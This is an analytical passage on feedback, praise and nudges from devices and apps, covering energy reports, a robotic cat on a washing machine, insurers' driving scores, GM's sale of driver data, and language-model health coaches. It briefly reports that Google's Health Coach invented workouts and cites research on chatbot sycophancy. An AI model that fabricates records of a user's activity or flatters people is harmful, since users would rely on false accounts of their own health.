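Two newer syntheses cover far more research but don't settle the dispute. *Emotion Beyond Bias* (2026) reports a study by Hu and colleagues (2025) that combined 14 meta-analyses, covering 1,638 studies and about 30 million people. The average *d* was 0.27, which changed little under one correction for publication bias but fell to 0.004 under another that may have overcorrected. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions*, by Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues (2025), found an average effect of 0.173 across 269 meta-analyses, or 0.063 after correction. These figures also cover incentives and "boosts", which try to improve people's skills, so they are not estimates for nudges alone.

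*Emotion Beyond Bias* also cites research on who responds to nudges. Telling people about a nudge didn't change how well it worked, but its effect did depend on whether they already wanted the option it favoured. If that is right, the late-night message should work best in version A, where the driver had asked for help. An insurer or advertiser pushing something the driver doesn't want should expect a nudge to work less well, and may have more reason to add praise or money.

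### Smiling faces on energy reports

Household energy is a good place to look for the effect of praise, because meters record how much people use and researchers have added approval to an existing nudge. The nudge compares a household's use with its neighbours', but a household using less than average may take the comparison as permission to use more.

Schultz, Nolan and colleagues (2007), in *The Constructive, Destructive, and Reconstructive Power of Social Norms*, tested a remedy on 290 households in San Marcos, California. Researchers hung notes on front doors with the household's recent electricity use, the neighbourhood average and tips for saving energy. On half of the notes they also drew a smiling face if the household had used less than average, or a frowning face if it had used more. The smile was earned praise rather than flattery, because it depended on how much electricity the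 household had used.

| Household and note | Daily use before (kWh) | Daily use after first note (kWh) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above average, comparison only | 21.47 | 20.25 | −1.22 |
| Above average, comparison and frown | 20.63 | 18.91 | −1.72 |
| Below average, comparison only | 10.38 | 11.27 | +0.89 |
| Below average, comparison and smile | 10.34 | 10.58 | +0.24 |

When the note had no face, low users increased their consumption. With a smile, their consumption rose only slightly, and the rise could easily be chance. High users saved half a kilowatt-hour more with a frown than without a face, but that difference could also be chance. The pattern was much the same three weeks after the second note.

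This famous result is less secure than it looks, because every household received a comparison and there was no group to show what would have happened without one. Households that happen to have a low reading one week tend to use more the next, and those with a high reading tend to use less, whatever message they receive. This may explain some of the rise among low users.

The fairest test of the smile is therefore to compare low users who got one with low users who didn't, since the notes were assigned at random. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the difference was 0.65 kWh a day after the first note, with a standard error of about 0.45, which is well within the range of chance. In the later period it was 0.88 kWh, with a standard error of about 0.43, which is barely significant by the usual standard. The smile probably helped, but a single study of this size can't establish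 by how much.

Schultz and colleagues explained in 2018 that they had wanted to help California and its local utilities reduce demand for electricity, a goal that came from outside the household. Low users did not particularly need the smiley face for their own sake, although they saved money by not increasing their use.

Opower, which produces energy reports for utilities, took up the idea. According to Enervee, which sells energy software, Opower's programme showed a smiling face to households that used less energy than their neighbours. Olson Zaltman's *Do they think what you think they think?* (2019), a consultancy's blog post, says these home energy reports save an average of only 1% to 2% a year per household.

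The economist Hunt Allcott had found much the same in *Social Norms and Energy Conservation* (2011), which used randomised trials covering about 600,000 households. The reports cut consumption by 2.0% on average. The heaviest users saved 6.3% and the lightest 0.3%, so light users as a group did not increase their consumption. To study the approving labels in the reports, Allcott compared households just on either side of the line between two labels. These households were nearly identical except for the label, and getting the better or worse one made no significant difference to how much energy they used next. This is evidence against a large effect from stronger praise, but it can't show whether light users would have become careless without any labels, because every report had them.

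*Emotion Beyond Bias* cites research showing that the savings fade by 10% to 20% a year once the reports stop. At that rate, a 2% saving would shrink to between 1.0% and 1.5% after three years.

### A robotic cat at the washing machine

Unlike a monthly report, an appliance can comment on behaviour immediately. *The Power of Negative Feedback from an Artificial Agent* (Midden and Ham, 2014) describes a series of laboratory experiments in which people programmed a simulated washing machine with feedback from a robotic cat. The cat was a head with movable lips, eyes and eyebrows. After each choice, such as a water temperature or spin speed, it gave a spoken verdict from "fantastic" to "awful", with a matching expression.

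Disapproval worked better than praise in all four experiments. In the first, with 33 participants, the cat's comments saved more energy than a display of the electricity used, and the largest changes came after negative comments. The second gave each person only praise or only disapproval, and disapproval still did better. To test whether people were simply responding to a clear verdict, Midden and Ham also replaced the cat for some participants with a red screen and a buzzer, or a green screen and a pleasant ring. The cat's comments still worked better than the lights and sounds, so the social form of the feedback seems to have mattered.

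The third experiment, with 120 people, varied the order of the washing tasks. Disapproval had a bigger advantage when similar loads came one after another, presumably because people could apply the correction straight away.

The fourth may explain why praise did so little. Midden and Ham asked 73 students to save energy, and asked some of them to get the clothes clean as well. On their index, energy use fell by 0.16 after disapproval and by 0.05 after praise. The second goal weakened the effect of praise but not of disapproval. Midden and Ham suggest that people praised for saving energy conclude that they have saved enough and turn their attention to the laundry. Households nearly always have a second goal of this kind, since people run a washing machine to get clothes clean.

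The index may exaggerate the advantage of disapproval over praise because it measures the change from one choice to the next. The cat disapproved after wasteful settings and praised after economical ones, and someone who has just chosen a very hot wash has more room to improve than someone who has chosen a cool one. The participants also had no real laundry to ruin and no electricity bill to pay.

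The findings seem to conflict with the review by Kluger and DeNisi, in which discouraging feedback made performance worse on average. The difference may be due to how specific the comment was. A user who gets "Awful" straight after choosing 90 degrees knows exactly what to change and can do so in a second, while a driver who gets a low monthly score learns much less about what to change. Midden and Ham also think that people may accept criticism more easily from a machine than from a person, although they did not test this.

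The results for the cat and the smiling face are also compatible. In San Marcos, praise was meant to keep people who were already doing well at that level. At the washing machine, the aim was to get people to change their settings. Praise may be better at maintaining good behaviour than at changing behaviour. If so, most of the compliments from a device that praises everybody would be wasted.

An appliance can also help people save energy without either. In earlier experiments that Midden and Ham describe, McCalley and Midden added an energy meter to a washing machine's controls and cut energy use by 18%, both in the laboratory and in the field. Midden and Ham stress that such feedback works best when people aim to save energy, so the figure may not apply to households without that goal.

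Manufacturers still have a commercial reason to prefer praise. Few people would buy a washing machine that insults them, and software that learns from user ratings would probably stop expressing disapproval too.

### Thermostats with two goals

A device can praise people without words. Google's Nest thermostats show a green leaf when the user chooses a temperature that saves energy. The leaf doesn't change the price of heating or rule out any temperature, so it meets those conditions for a nudge. It is also praise that depends on behaviour, since a wasteful setting doesn't earn it. The temperature needed for a leaf depends partly on the household's usual settings, which makes the leaf a very simple hypernudge.

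The experiments with faces and cats suggest that a leaf may help a careful household stay careful but is less likely to change a wasteful one. Losing the leaf could matter more than seeing it, because its disappearance as the user turns up the heating is a mild form of disapproval that comes while the user can still turn the dial back.

Electricity companies run programmes through the same thermostats, including one Google has offered called Rush Hour Rewards. On a hot afternoon, when demand is close to what the grid can supply, the utility sends a signal to enrolled homes. Their thermostats may cool the house in advance and then let it warm up during peak hours. The household can usually override the change.

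The utility typically offers households an incentive to join, such as a bill credit. It then sets a default temperature, which the household can reject. This default is a nudge if the household loses nothing by rejecting it, but it is part of the incentive if the credit depends on accepting it.

The leaf and the utility's programme promote different things. A household that pays the same price at all hours saves money by using less electricity. The utility wants it to use less at particular times, and cooling a house in advance can use as much electricity overall as cooling it later. The household may still gain from the credit and from a more reliable supply. But if the thermostat also displayed a leaf for accepting the utility's setting, it would mislead people who have learned that a leaf means lower bills.

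A language model could explain such a difference or obscure it with friendly wording. The trial by Li and colleagues in Beijing dormitories comes closest to testing a language-model energy coach. Its results suggest that proposing a specific action can achieve more than better presentation, but it was too short to show whether students would eventually tire of the advice.

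## Driving scores and insurers' goals

Utilities pay households a credit for using less power at busy hours, and car insurers make drivers a similar offer on a larger scale. In usage-based insurance, the price depends partly on telematics, the driving data that sensors in a car or phone collect and transmit. About one in four US drivers now opts into such a programme, according to ScienceBlog's *Car Insurance Apps That Monitor Driving Cut Speeding by 13%*. The apps score drivers, give them tips and sometimes congratulate them. Version B of the invented late-trip message, in which the insurer sets the goal, would come from such a programme.

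### From a touch of the brakes to a premium

When a driver brakes for a traffic light, the phone's accelerometer measures how sharply the car slows, and satellite positioning gives its location and speed. Software has to determine whether the phone's owner was the driver or a passenger.

The software then determines whether the braking counts as an event. *A Randomized Field Trial of Smartphone-Based Feedback Designed to Encourage Safe Driving* (Ebert, McDonald and colleagues, 2025) used an app with the same algorithms as many insurers' programmes. The app records a hard brake when the car slows at 0.30 g or more, or about 6.6 miles per hour every second. Some researchers set the threshold at 0.40 g. Braking at 0.35 g is therefore recorded as a hard brake only under the lower threshold.

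Next, the software turns events into rates. Six hard brakes in 200 miles, for example, make three per 100 miles. For speeding and phone use, the rate is seconds per hour of driving. A formula converts each rate into a score from 0 to 100. Tesla publishes its formula, but Cambridge Mobile Telematics, which licenses the app's technology, does not. Ebert and colleagues told their participants that fewer than three hard brakes per 100 miles would earn roughly 90 or more. The study's overall score was the plain average of the braking, acceleration, speed and phone-use scores. Insurers usually rate more than four factors, some of which, such as mileage, are hard for a driver to change.

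The driver sees the scores in an app, along with tips. Some insurers send these as notifications, and others leave the driver to check the app. After three to six months, the insurer typically offers a discount on the next policy based on how safely the person drove, although very risky drivers may face a higher price. The discount, which is an incentive rather than a nudge, saves customers about $250 a year on average.

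Drivers want fewer crashes, which would also mean fewer claims for insurers, so their interests overlap a good deal. Their interests differ when the safer choice means giving up something that matters to the driver but not to the insurer, such as an evening with friends that ends after midnight.

Scores are also an imperfect measure of safe driving. Hard braking counts against drivers largely because it can indicate following too closely, but sometimes it prevents a collision. The tips that Ebert and colleagues sent out included "If you need to slam on the brake to prevent a crash, please do!" A driver who took this advice would presumably still lose points, since an accelerometer can't detect the reason for braking.

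### Coaching from a carmaker and an insurer

Volvo introduced its Safety Coach app in August 2026. Carscoops' *Your Volvo Can Grade Your Driving For Cheaper Insurance Premiums* describes an optional program that scores braking, acceleration and cornering. It appears on the car's display and in Volvo's phone app, offers tips during the drive and encourages drivers to raise their score. Mikael Ljung Aust, a driver behaviour expert at Volvo, says other people can anticipate a car more easily when it keeps to expected speeds and avoids abrupt manoeuvres. Drivers in Sweden and Norway who share their data with the insurer Volvia may get a cheaper policy. Volvo plans to bring the app to the United States and other European countries soon after its launch.

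In the Swedish article *Billigare försäkring* ("Cheaper insurance"), Karlgren (2026) asked readers whether they would accept full-time monitoring in exchange for a lower premium.

A driver who uses Safety Coach and keeps the data private is close to version A of the invented example, where the push serves the driver's own aim. If the driver shares data with Volvia, the same advice to corner more gently also serves the insurer and may affect the price of insurance, though the driver has at least agreed to this change. Drivers can get the coaching without sharing data as long as Volvo keeps the two choices separate.

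*Discovery uses AI to reduce risky driving* (Malinga, 2026) describes the Advanced Driving Instructor, a coach that the South African insurer Discovery Insure added to its own app in January 2026. The software looks for recurring patterns in a client's speeding, braking, acceleration, cornering and phone use. It picks the behaviour that most needs attention, sets a short-term goal for it, sends coaching messages, and uses the client's progress to decide what to do next. Some goals are streaks, which require the client to meet a target over a set number of days.

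Between 45% and 50% of clients receive a goal in any given month, and Discovery has sent more than 30 million coaching notifications in ten months. It insured about 278,000 vehicles in mid-2025, so this averages roughly 100 notifications per vehicle, though some clients will have received many more than others. Discovery is also experimenting with the messages' wording, frequency and presentation. These experiments and the changing goals make the instructor a good example of a hypernudge. It works alongside the financial rewards in Discovery's Vitality Drive programme.

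Michael Rodewijk, Discovery's chief analytics officer, says clients with goals have reduced risky driving events by 3% to 10%. Of those who reach a goal, 68% keep up the improvement the following month. Clients who open the app every day reach their goals 49% more often, and improvement has been 3.7 times as large with streak goals.

None of these figures shows that the coaching caused the improvement. Discovery's software coaches drivers on behaviours that have been going badly, and a better month tends to follow an unusually bad one, as with the electricity readings in San Marcos. A driver who braked hard more often in March because of roadworks would improve in April, once the roadworks ended, even without notifications.

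The comparisons between clients have a different weakness, because people who open an insurance app every day probably care more than most about their driving or the rewards. Similarly, Rodewijk reports that clients who reached their last goal are 2.6 times more likely to reach the next, but they may simply be the clients who find goals easy. To measure the instructor's effect, Discovery would have to withhold goals from a random half of the clients whom the software had picked to receive them.

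### A trial with a control group

Ebert and colleagues, at the University of Pennsylvania, ran an experiment of this kind for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a US charity funded partly by motor clubs and their affiliated insurers. They recruited drivers through Facebook and Instagram and followed them for 24 weeks. For the first six weeks, the app recorded their driving without giving feedback. The researchers then randomly assigned 1,449 drivers to four groups for a 12-week programme, and kept recording for six weeks after it ended.

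The 372 drivers in the observation group received no feedback. The other three groups received a text message about their scores every Sunday, a safety tip every Monday, and up to $100 at the end, depending on their overall score. They differed in their goals:

- The standard group (369 drivers) received scores and tips for all four behaviours, much as insurers' customers do.
- The assigned-goal group (356) worked on the behaviour with the lowest score. The first target was usually five points above the driver's starting score, and it rose by five whenever the driver met it. After three misses in a row, the driver moved on to another behaviour.
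- The chosen-goal group (352) picked a behaviour and set their own targets.

All three kinds of feedback made people drive more safely than the observation group. These are the averages during the programme, adjusted for differences between drivers:

| Measure | Observation | Standard | Assigned goal | Chosen goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score (100 is safest) | 76.2 | 78.8 | 79.4 | 79.4 |
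| Speeding, minutes per hour | 2.3 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Hard brakes per 100 miles | 9.7 | 7.8 | 8.2 | 7.7 |
| Rapid accelerations per 100 miles | 11.5 | 9.2 | 8.6 | 9.7 |
| Handheld phone use, minutes per hour | 3.6 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 3.6 |

Depending on the group, speeding fell by 11% to 13% compared with the observation group, hard braking by 16% to 21% and rapid acceleration by 16% to 25%. Phone use did not change.

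The study found no clear difference between assigned goals, self-chosen goals and standard feedback. Assigned goals came closest to beating standard feedback, but the difference could have been due to chance after the researchers adjusted for the number of comparisons. The groups may have been too alike for a fair test, because everyone who received feedback could see all four scores. In the first week, drivers with standard feedback tried to improve 1.7 behaviours on average, compared with 1.4 for those who chose their own goal. These results do not settle whether letting drivers choose their own goals matters morally.

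The observation group also shows that before-and-after figures can be misleading. In the standard group, hard braking fell by about 8%, from 8.5 hard brakes per 100 miles before the programme to 7.8 during it. Over the same period, the observation group's rate rose from 8.8 to 9.7. Compared with the observation group, standard feedback reduced hard braking by about 20%, so a before-and-after figure would have understated the effect by more than half. This comparison is rough because only the later figures are adjusted. Discovery's figures could also understate the effect, or they could overstate it.

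Participants' own opinions were also a poor guide to whether their driving had improved. About half of the observation group agreed that the programme had helped them drive more safely, although they had received no feedback on their driving and their average score hadn't changed.

Some of the messages praised drivers. Those who picked a behaviour to work on saw "Great choice!" and then a request to set a target. The compliment appeared whether or not the choice was sensible, so it was very mild flattery by the definition used here. On a weekly web page, drivers with goals also had a cartoon car that gained features when they met a target. When the car gained massage seats, for example, they saw "Way to go!" That praise was deserved, because drivers who fell well short saw "Oh no!" and lost a feature.

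The trial can't isolate the effect of the praise because no two groups differed only in praise. Drivers with goals and a cartoon car did no better overall than those with standard feedback, which suggests that these extras, including the compliments, added little. But drivers with goals opened the page in only about a quarter of the weeks, so they didn't read many of the compliments.

The effect of the bonus is also hard to separate from that of the feedback. Two-thirds of the drivers who could earn the bonus called it very or extremely helpful, a larger share than said the same of the texts or the tips. But on average they earned only $2.67 more than the observation group would have earned for its driving, so most of the bonus money rewarded people for driving as they already did.

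The trial measured driving rather than crashes. ScienceBlog reports Ebert's estimate that the United States would have 300,000 fewer crashes a year if every driver joined such a programme. The estimate depends on gentler driving reducing crashes as expected. About 5% of drivers in each group reported having been in a crash during the trial, but the trial was too small to detect a modest difference between groups.

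### An "A" for phone use

The failure to change phone use matters because handling a phone multiplies the odds of a crash by somewhere between two and 12, according to research that Ebert and colleagues cite. Their explanation is that the scores were too generous. The four scales looked alike, but a 90 was much easier to earn on some of them than on others:

| Behaviour | Roughly what earned 90 or more | Average driver before the programme | Average score |
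|---|---|---|---|
| Handheld phone use | Under 3 minutes per hour | 3.8 minutes | 92.5 |
| Speeding by 10 mph or more | Under 15 seconds per hour | 2.4 minutes | 71.2 |
| Hard braking | Under 3 per 100 miles | 8.6 | 75.6 |
| Rapid acceleration | Under 1 per 100 miles | 10.3 | 67.3 |

The scale allowed 12 times as many seconds of phone use as of speeding. On average, drivers held a phone for 6.3% of their driving time, and they received a phone-use score in the nineties. Ebert told ScienceBlog that the programme had in effect given the average driver an "A", when the danger justified a "C". Drivers seem to have believed the grade. Only 24% of those who received feedback tried to reduce their phone use in the first week, compared with 47% who worked on acceleration. The software assigned goals by lowest score, so only 4% of the assigned-goal group started with phone use.

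A device can therefore mislead drivers without flattering them in its messages. "Well done" after a 93 depends on the score, and a driver with a lower score might not receive it. The undeserved approval comes from the scoring formula, which neither the driver nor the person who wrote the message is likely to check.

A stricter grade might also have failed, because phones are tempting, but two earlier trials suggest that it had some chance of working. The trials, published in 2024 in *JAMA Network Open* and *PNAS*, recruited customers of the US insurer Progressive who were already in its usage-based programme. According to a summary by Ebert and colleagues, drivers who received extra feedback and rewards used handheld phones significantly less than a control group, and in some cases the improvement lasted for weeks after the rewards stopped. These programmes focused on a single behaviour,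 set manageable goals and paid out every week. Ebert thinks that small weekly rewards can motivate people much more than one large payment at the end. However, the Progressive trials differed from the later one in several ways, so they don't prove that the lenient grade caused the later one to fail.

Insurers may face a difficult choice about how strict to make driving scores. Scores have to be strict enough to show drivers what to change, but people may delete an app that keeps criticising them, and the insurer can then no longer coach them or use their driving to set prices. Strict scores can also worsen the driving of those who keep the app, since discouraging feedback made performance worse on average in Kluger and DeNisi's review.

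A lenient app can even be better for road safety than a strict one if enough more people use it. Suppose a strict app reduces risky driving by 20% among the 100,000 people willing to use it, and a lenient app reduces it by 8% among 300,000. If everyone started out driving alike, the lenient app would prevent a fifth more risky driving in total. But this only works if the lenient app reduces risky driving at all, and the Pennsylvania trial found no reduction in phone use.

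Ebert and colleagues recommend normalising the scores, which means adjusting each scale so that an average driver, for example, gets the same grade for phone use as for braking. This would have corrected the "A", although an average is a poor standard when most people do something dangerous. Tesla's approach, which converts each habit into predicted collisions, comes closer to what drivers need to know. An app could also tell drivers plainly, but in a friendly tone, that they held a phone for nearly four minutes of every hour.

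Commercial pressure works against both remedies. The technology allows an insurer to show customers one score and set prices with another, so it could congratulate people on driving that it privately counted as risky. There is no evidence here that any insurer does this, but customers would have trouble finding out if one did.

### What happens when the monitoring ends

Ebert and colleagues found little sign that drivers behaved well only until they had secured the discount. In the six weeks after the messages stopped, the three feedback groups still had average overall scores of about 79, compared with 76.2 for the observation group, and they still spent less time speeding. On hard braking and rapid acceleration, only the assigned-goal group was still clearly better than the observation group. The other two groups' averages were also better, but the differences could be due to chance.

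Results were less encouraging in Jin and Vasserman's large 2021 study of one of these insurance programmes, which Ebert and colleagues describe. Customers drove much more safely while they were monitored, but their crash claims rose once monitoring ended. They still made fewer claims than customers who had never joined, perhaps partly because these programmes attract safer drivers.

The two results are compatible. In the Pennsylvania trial, the feedback and the chance of a bonus stopped after 12 weeks, but the app stayed on people's phones and the researchers kept paying them to leave it running. The drivers knew somebody could still see how they drove. Jin and Vasserman looked at customers whose monitoring had stopped. People may keep up safer habits without praise, tips or money as long as they feel observed. An insurer that believed this would have a reason to make the monitoring permanent.

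### General Motors and Smart Driver

All these programmes depend on drivers knowing that the insurer is involved, but many General Motors (GM) drivers did not know. GM's OnStar service provides emergency help, voice assistance and navigation. From 2016 to 2024, GM also enrolled millions of drivers in Smart Driver, a feature that tracked their driving habits. According to *Attorney General Rayfield Leads States in $220M Settlement With GM* (Nguyen, 2026), a statement from Oregon's Department of Justice, GM presented the feature as a way for drivers to improve their safety and promised not to share the data with insurers without permission.

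The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, alleged that the enrolment process was confusing and misleading and that some customers didn't know they had joined. Most customers signed up at a dealership while buying a car. *GM settles with 36 states for selling driver data* (Smalley, 2026) reports the states' allegations that dealership staff earned bonuses for enrolling customers and that GM ranked dealerships by enrolment figures. GM also wrongly told more than 370,000 customers that they were not enrolled. It later unenrolled them without telling them of the mistake, and brokers and insurers kept the data already collected.

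GM allegedly began selling the data in 2020 to two brokers, LexisNexis Risk Solutions and Verisk Analytics, and reportedly earned about $20 million from the sales, according to the Los Angeles County District Attorney's Office. The brokers passed the data on to insurers. The records covered the number of trips, when each started and ended, how often the driver braked or accelerated quickly, and whether they broke the speed limit. The FTC also lists late-night driving and location data recorded as often as every three seconds. Insurers used the resulting reports to set prices and sometimes refuse cover. One customer complained to GM, "I pay you, now you're making me pay more to my insurance company."

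These drivers thought they had version A of the invented example but were getting version B. The feedback may have been accurate and useful, and the case against GM does not depend on flattery. But drivers who believe their score is private have no reason to ask who else benefits from raising it.

The secrecy also removed the usual justification for usage-based pricing. A discount can encourage people to brake more gently only if they know about it, so the hidden use of the data could raise premiums without improving anyone's driving. But it gave insurers information about people who would never have volunteered for monitoring and who may well have been riskier than those who do.

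GM shut down Smart Driver less than two months after a 2024 *New York Times* investigation exposed the sales, according to Michigan Public's *General Motors agrees to not sell driver behavior data for five years* (2026). The FTC announced a proposed settlement in January 2025 and finalised it on 14 January 2026, according to MLex's *US FTC finalizes order settling claims that GM, OnStar sold geolocation data* (2026). The order is now in force and, according to the FTC, bans GM for five years from disclosing drivers' location and behaviour to consumer reporting agencies, the legal category that includes these brokers. For 20 years, GM must also get drivers' express consent before collecting, using or sharing data from their cars, with exceptions such as emergencies, and must let them obtain their data and ask for its deletion. After the five-year ban, GM could therefore sell driving data to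 such agencies again if drivers agreed.

State cases followed. In May 2026 GM agreed to pay $12.75 million in California, subject to court approval. Bloomberg Law's *General Motors to Pay $12 Million to End Driver Data Probe* (2026) calls this the largest fine under the state's privacy law. On 29 October GM agreed to pay $220 million to 36 states, about 11 times what it had reportedly earned from the sales. A lawsuit by Texas was still pending then. GM says it has strengthened its privacy practices.

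LexisNexis is now offering insurers software that calculates the driving score on the driver's own phone, according to Carscoops' *Your Insurer's App May Soon Judge Your Driving From Your Phone*. The software was developed with a company called IMS, and drivers would have to opt in. The insurer receives the score and some related information, but the raw driving data stays on the phone, which should leave less data for anyone to resell. LexisNexis hasn't said which uses of the phone lower the score or how the software recognises a passenger. A driver who loses points because a passenger borrowed their phone may see only a lower score and a tip about distraction.

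## Health devices and the goals of those who pay for them

A driver who dislikes an insurer's app can usually decline to be scored and pay the ordinary premium. Refusing is harder when the device is a medical treatment, or when a public agency has given it to someone who couldn't afford to buy it.

Health devices give their users praise and targets. Smart scales send each weight reading to a coaching app, the app for a breathing machine awards badges, and a companion robot may chat with its owner before suggesting exercise. People often buy their own watches and rings, but a life or health insurer may subsidise a watch, and an employer may hand out trackers. Public programmes pay for some breathing machines and robots.

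Participants, rather than the organisation behind a programme, sometimes choose the target. *Quantifying Time-Varying Physical Activity Intervention Effects via Functional Regression* (2026) describes STEP UP, a trial that used points and levels to get 602 employees of Deloitte Consulting walking more. Each employee wore a step-counting watch and picked their own daily goal.

### Coaches for watches and rings

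Three makers of wearable devices now offer coaches built on language models. Google announced the worldwide release of its Health Coach in May 2026. Oura, the ring maker, offers Advisor. WHOOP, the wristband maker, has a coach that sends notifications based on what users have shared about their lives. The table follows the makers' descriptions, except that Oura's two tones come from Tom's Guide's *Oura Ring's AI-powered 'Advisor' is rolling out now*.

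| Coach | Who sets the goal | Tone | Who starts the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Health Coach | The user, who can change it at any time | Celebrates achievements | User or coach |
| Oura Advisor | The user | The user picks a supportive voice or a more direct one | Mainly the user |
| WHOOP | The user | Holds users to their plans | User or coach |

By these accounts, all three coaches resemble version A of the late-trip example, because the user sets the goal. The maker still decides what counts as a good night and how much to say about a bad one. Someone who picks Oura's supportive voice has asked for encouragement, but presumably not for a rosier account of their sleep. Oura could check whether the voice changes the account by giving the model data from the same bad week under both settings and comparing its judgements as well as its wording.

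The coaches can hold much more than step counts. WHOOP sorts the information its coach stores into seven categories, including health history and mood, and lets users edit or delete any entry. Google promises not to use Fitbit users' health data for Google Ads. An employer or insurer might still receive data, depending on what else the user has agreed to share. An insurer would learn far more from a user's notes on mood and work stress than from their step counts.

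A coach's praise is also only as reliable as its record of what the user did. Android Authority's *Google's AI-powered Health Coach is doing exactly what you feared it would* (2026) describes an early trial in which the coach made up workouts. If it congratulated someone on one of these, the praise would be consistent with its record but undeserved, because the record would be false.

### What trials of coaching messages have found

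*Bloom* (Jörke, Chung and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of a language-model coach. Its 54 participants used an exercise app with weekly plans, activity tracking and a garden on the phone's lock screen that grew as they progressed. Roughly half also had Beebo, a chatbot that discussed their goals and wrote encouraging, non-judgmental notifications.

After four weeks, people with Beebo enjoyed exercise more, believed more strongly that it benefited them, and were kinder to themselves when they missed a goal. They also spent more than five times as long in the app. But they were no more active than people without Beebo. In both groups, the number of people who got the recommended 150 minutes of exercise a week doubled.

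The study was too small to rule out a modest benefit, and its researchers had not designed it to find one. They suggest that a better attitude to exercise may help people keep exercising for longer, which a four-week study couldn't show. Still, a company that judged the two versions by time spent in the app would have considered Beebo a great success.

Jörke and colleagues also summarise Loerakker and colleagues' study of WHOOP's coach. Participants had mixed impressions of the coach, and most often complained that its replies were generic and impersonal and that it focused too much on performance.

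A much larger trial, reported in *A Personalized Exercise Assistant using Reinforcement Learning (PEARL)*, tested tailored nudges without a chatbot. Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 13,463 Fitbit users into four groups. One group received no nudges, one received random nudges, and one received nudges chosen by fixed rules based on a survey. For the fourth group, an algorithm learned which messages to send and when. After a month, this group was walking 296 more steps a day than the group without nudges and 238 more than the group with fixed rules.

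The adaptive messages did better than fixed ones in a randomised comparison, which is the kind of evidence that Yeung's argument about hypernudges lacked. But the effect was small by the second month, when the lead over people without nudges had shrunk to 210 steps, or about two minutes' walking. The main analysis also covered only 7,711 of the people who had enrolled, and 86% of them were women.

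Few trials have varied a coach's tone while keeping the rest of the programme the same. *Supplementary Information C*, a set of trial summaries, describes one such trial, of an exercise app called Exerbot. One version of the app's chatbot made small talk and jokes, showed empathy, talked about its relationship with the user and described its own supposed experiences and feelings. The other version did none of this. After a week, users of the warm version had increased their daily steps by 301 more than the others had, with a plausible range from 2 fewer to 604 more. Warmth may help a little, at least at first. The trial didn't test the effect of praise.

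Users of Stanford's My Heart Counts app preferred messages written by an AI model to those written by human experts, according to the university's *AI coach rewrites the rules of cardiovascular research* (2026). In a new trial, the app counts each person's steps during a week of encouraging AI messages and a week of generic step reminders, in random order. The trial was still open to new participants in May 2026. The AI messages are both more encouraging than the reminders and better suited to the person's readiness to exercise, so even a clear result wouldn't show which difference had helped.

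The best health result comes from a trial at Johns Hopkins University. HealthDay (2025) reports that researchers randomly referred 368 adults at risk of diabetes to either an automated programme, with an app and a digital scale, or one with human coaches. A year later, 31.7% of the first group and 31.9% of the second had met the official benchmarks for reducing their risk, according to Patient Care Online. More people started the automated programme (93.4% against 82.7%) and more finished it. Even so, participants seem to have found it unsatisfying, judging by the title of EMJ's report on a follow-up study, *AI Unsatisfying for Diabetes Prevention Coaching*. People can evidently do as well with a coach they don't much enjoy, the reverse of what happened with Beebo.

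In an experiment outside health care, reported in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), the share of a chatbot's arguments that supported users' existing leanings was the best predictor of the chatbot's effect on their choices, and flattery was the worst. The comparison is only suggestive, because it relied on uncontrolled differences between conversations. But if it holds for health coaches, the reasons a coach gives for an earlier bedtime matter more than a "well done".

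### Rewards from insurers and employers

Insurers can combine praise with financial incentives. Discovery, the South African group behind the driving coach with changing goals, also rewards exercise through its Vitality programme. Members can get an Apple Watch for an initial fee and then make monthly payments that shrink as they exercise more. Vitality's *Nudging you forward* says these payments can fall to zero, and that members experience any payment as "a surcharge, which is to be avoided".

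This design relies on loss aversion, the tendency to dislike a loss more than one likes a gain of the same size. Suppose members pay $25 in an inactive month and nothing in an active one. A $25 prize for exercising would give them the same financial incentive, but paying $25 for a watch they already wear should feel worse than missing a prize. In its article, Vitality classifies its weekly rewards as "nudge theory", but rewards of any significant value are incentives, like the insurers' driving discounts.

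Discovery commissioned the research institute RAND Europe to evaluate the offer, according to RAND's *Assessing the role of incentives in promoting physical activity*. *Incentives and physical activity* (Hafner, Pollard and van Stolk, 2018) used data on 422,643 members in three countries, a figure Muoio reported for MobiHealthNews. Members who took the watch had 4.8 more active days a month than members with only the ordinary rewards. That is an increase of 34%, which implies about 19 active days a month compared with about 14.

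The figure comes with a large caveat because members chose whether to take the watch, as Active Black Country's *Incentives and physical activity (Vitality)* notes. The watch costs less the more its owner exercises, so it is a good deal mainly for people who expect to exercise. Comparing people's activity before and after they joined doesn't fully remove this self-selection. Suppose some members have just resolved to get fit and will exercise five more days a month with or without the watch. If only they take it, watch owners will improve by five days and everyone else by none, even if the watch does nothing. The subtitle of the RAND report accordingly calls the result an "association".

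Two large experiments with workplace wellness programmes show how much self-selection can matter. Zirui Song and Katherine Baicker (2019) studied about 33,000 employees of the US retailer BJ's Wholesale Club, which introduced a programme at 20 randomly chosen sites out of 160. After 18 months, employees at those sites were about 8 percentage points more likely to report regular exercise and about 14 points more likely to report managing their weight. But there was no clear difference in clinical measures such as blood pressure, in health care spending, or in absence from work.

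The second experiment, by Damon Jones, David Molitor and Julian Reif (2019), involved nearly 5,000 employees of the University of Illinois. The researchers invited a randomly chosen group to join a programme and paid them to take part. In the first year the programme had no clear effect on medical spending or on most kinds of behaviour. The results were precise enough to rule out 84% of the estimates in earlier studies of medical spending and absence. When the researchers compared participants with non-participants, as many of those studies had done, the programme appeared to work, because the people who joined had already been healthier and cheaper to insure.

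These experiments are a good reason not to treat the whole 34% as the effect of the watch. They don't show that Vitality's offer fails, because Vitality pays for one measured behaviour, whereas the workplace programmes offered health checks and classes on many subjects, and neither experiment tested a device that praises its wearer. An insurer should also care about more than activity, since BJ's employees reported healthier habits but cost no less.

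A life insurer and its customers both benefit if the customers live longer, so their goals mostly coincide. Their goals can differ in a month when a customer is ill or has a sore knee and should rest. A customer who rests and misses the activity target has to pay for the watch, and a message congratulating them on closing the gap to the target would be poor medical advice.

### Breathing machines that report to insurers

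People with sleep apnoea repeatedly stop breathing while asleep. The usual treatment is a continuous positive airway pressure (CPAP) machine, which blows air through a mask to keep the airway open. Many people find the mask uncomfortable, and about a third don't use the machine as directed.

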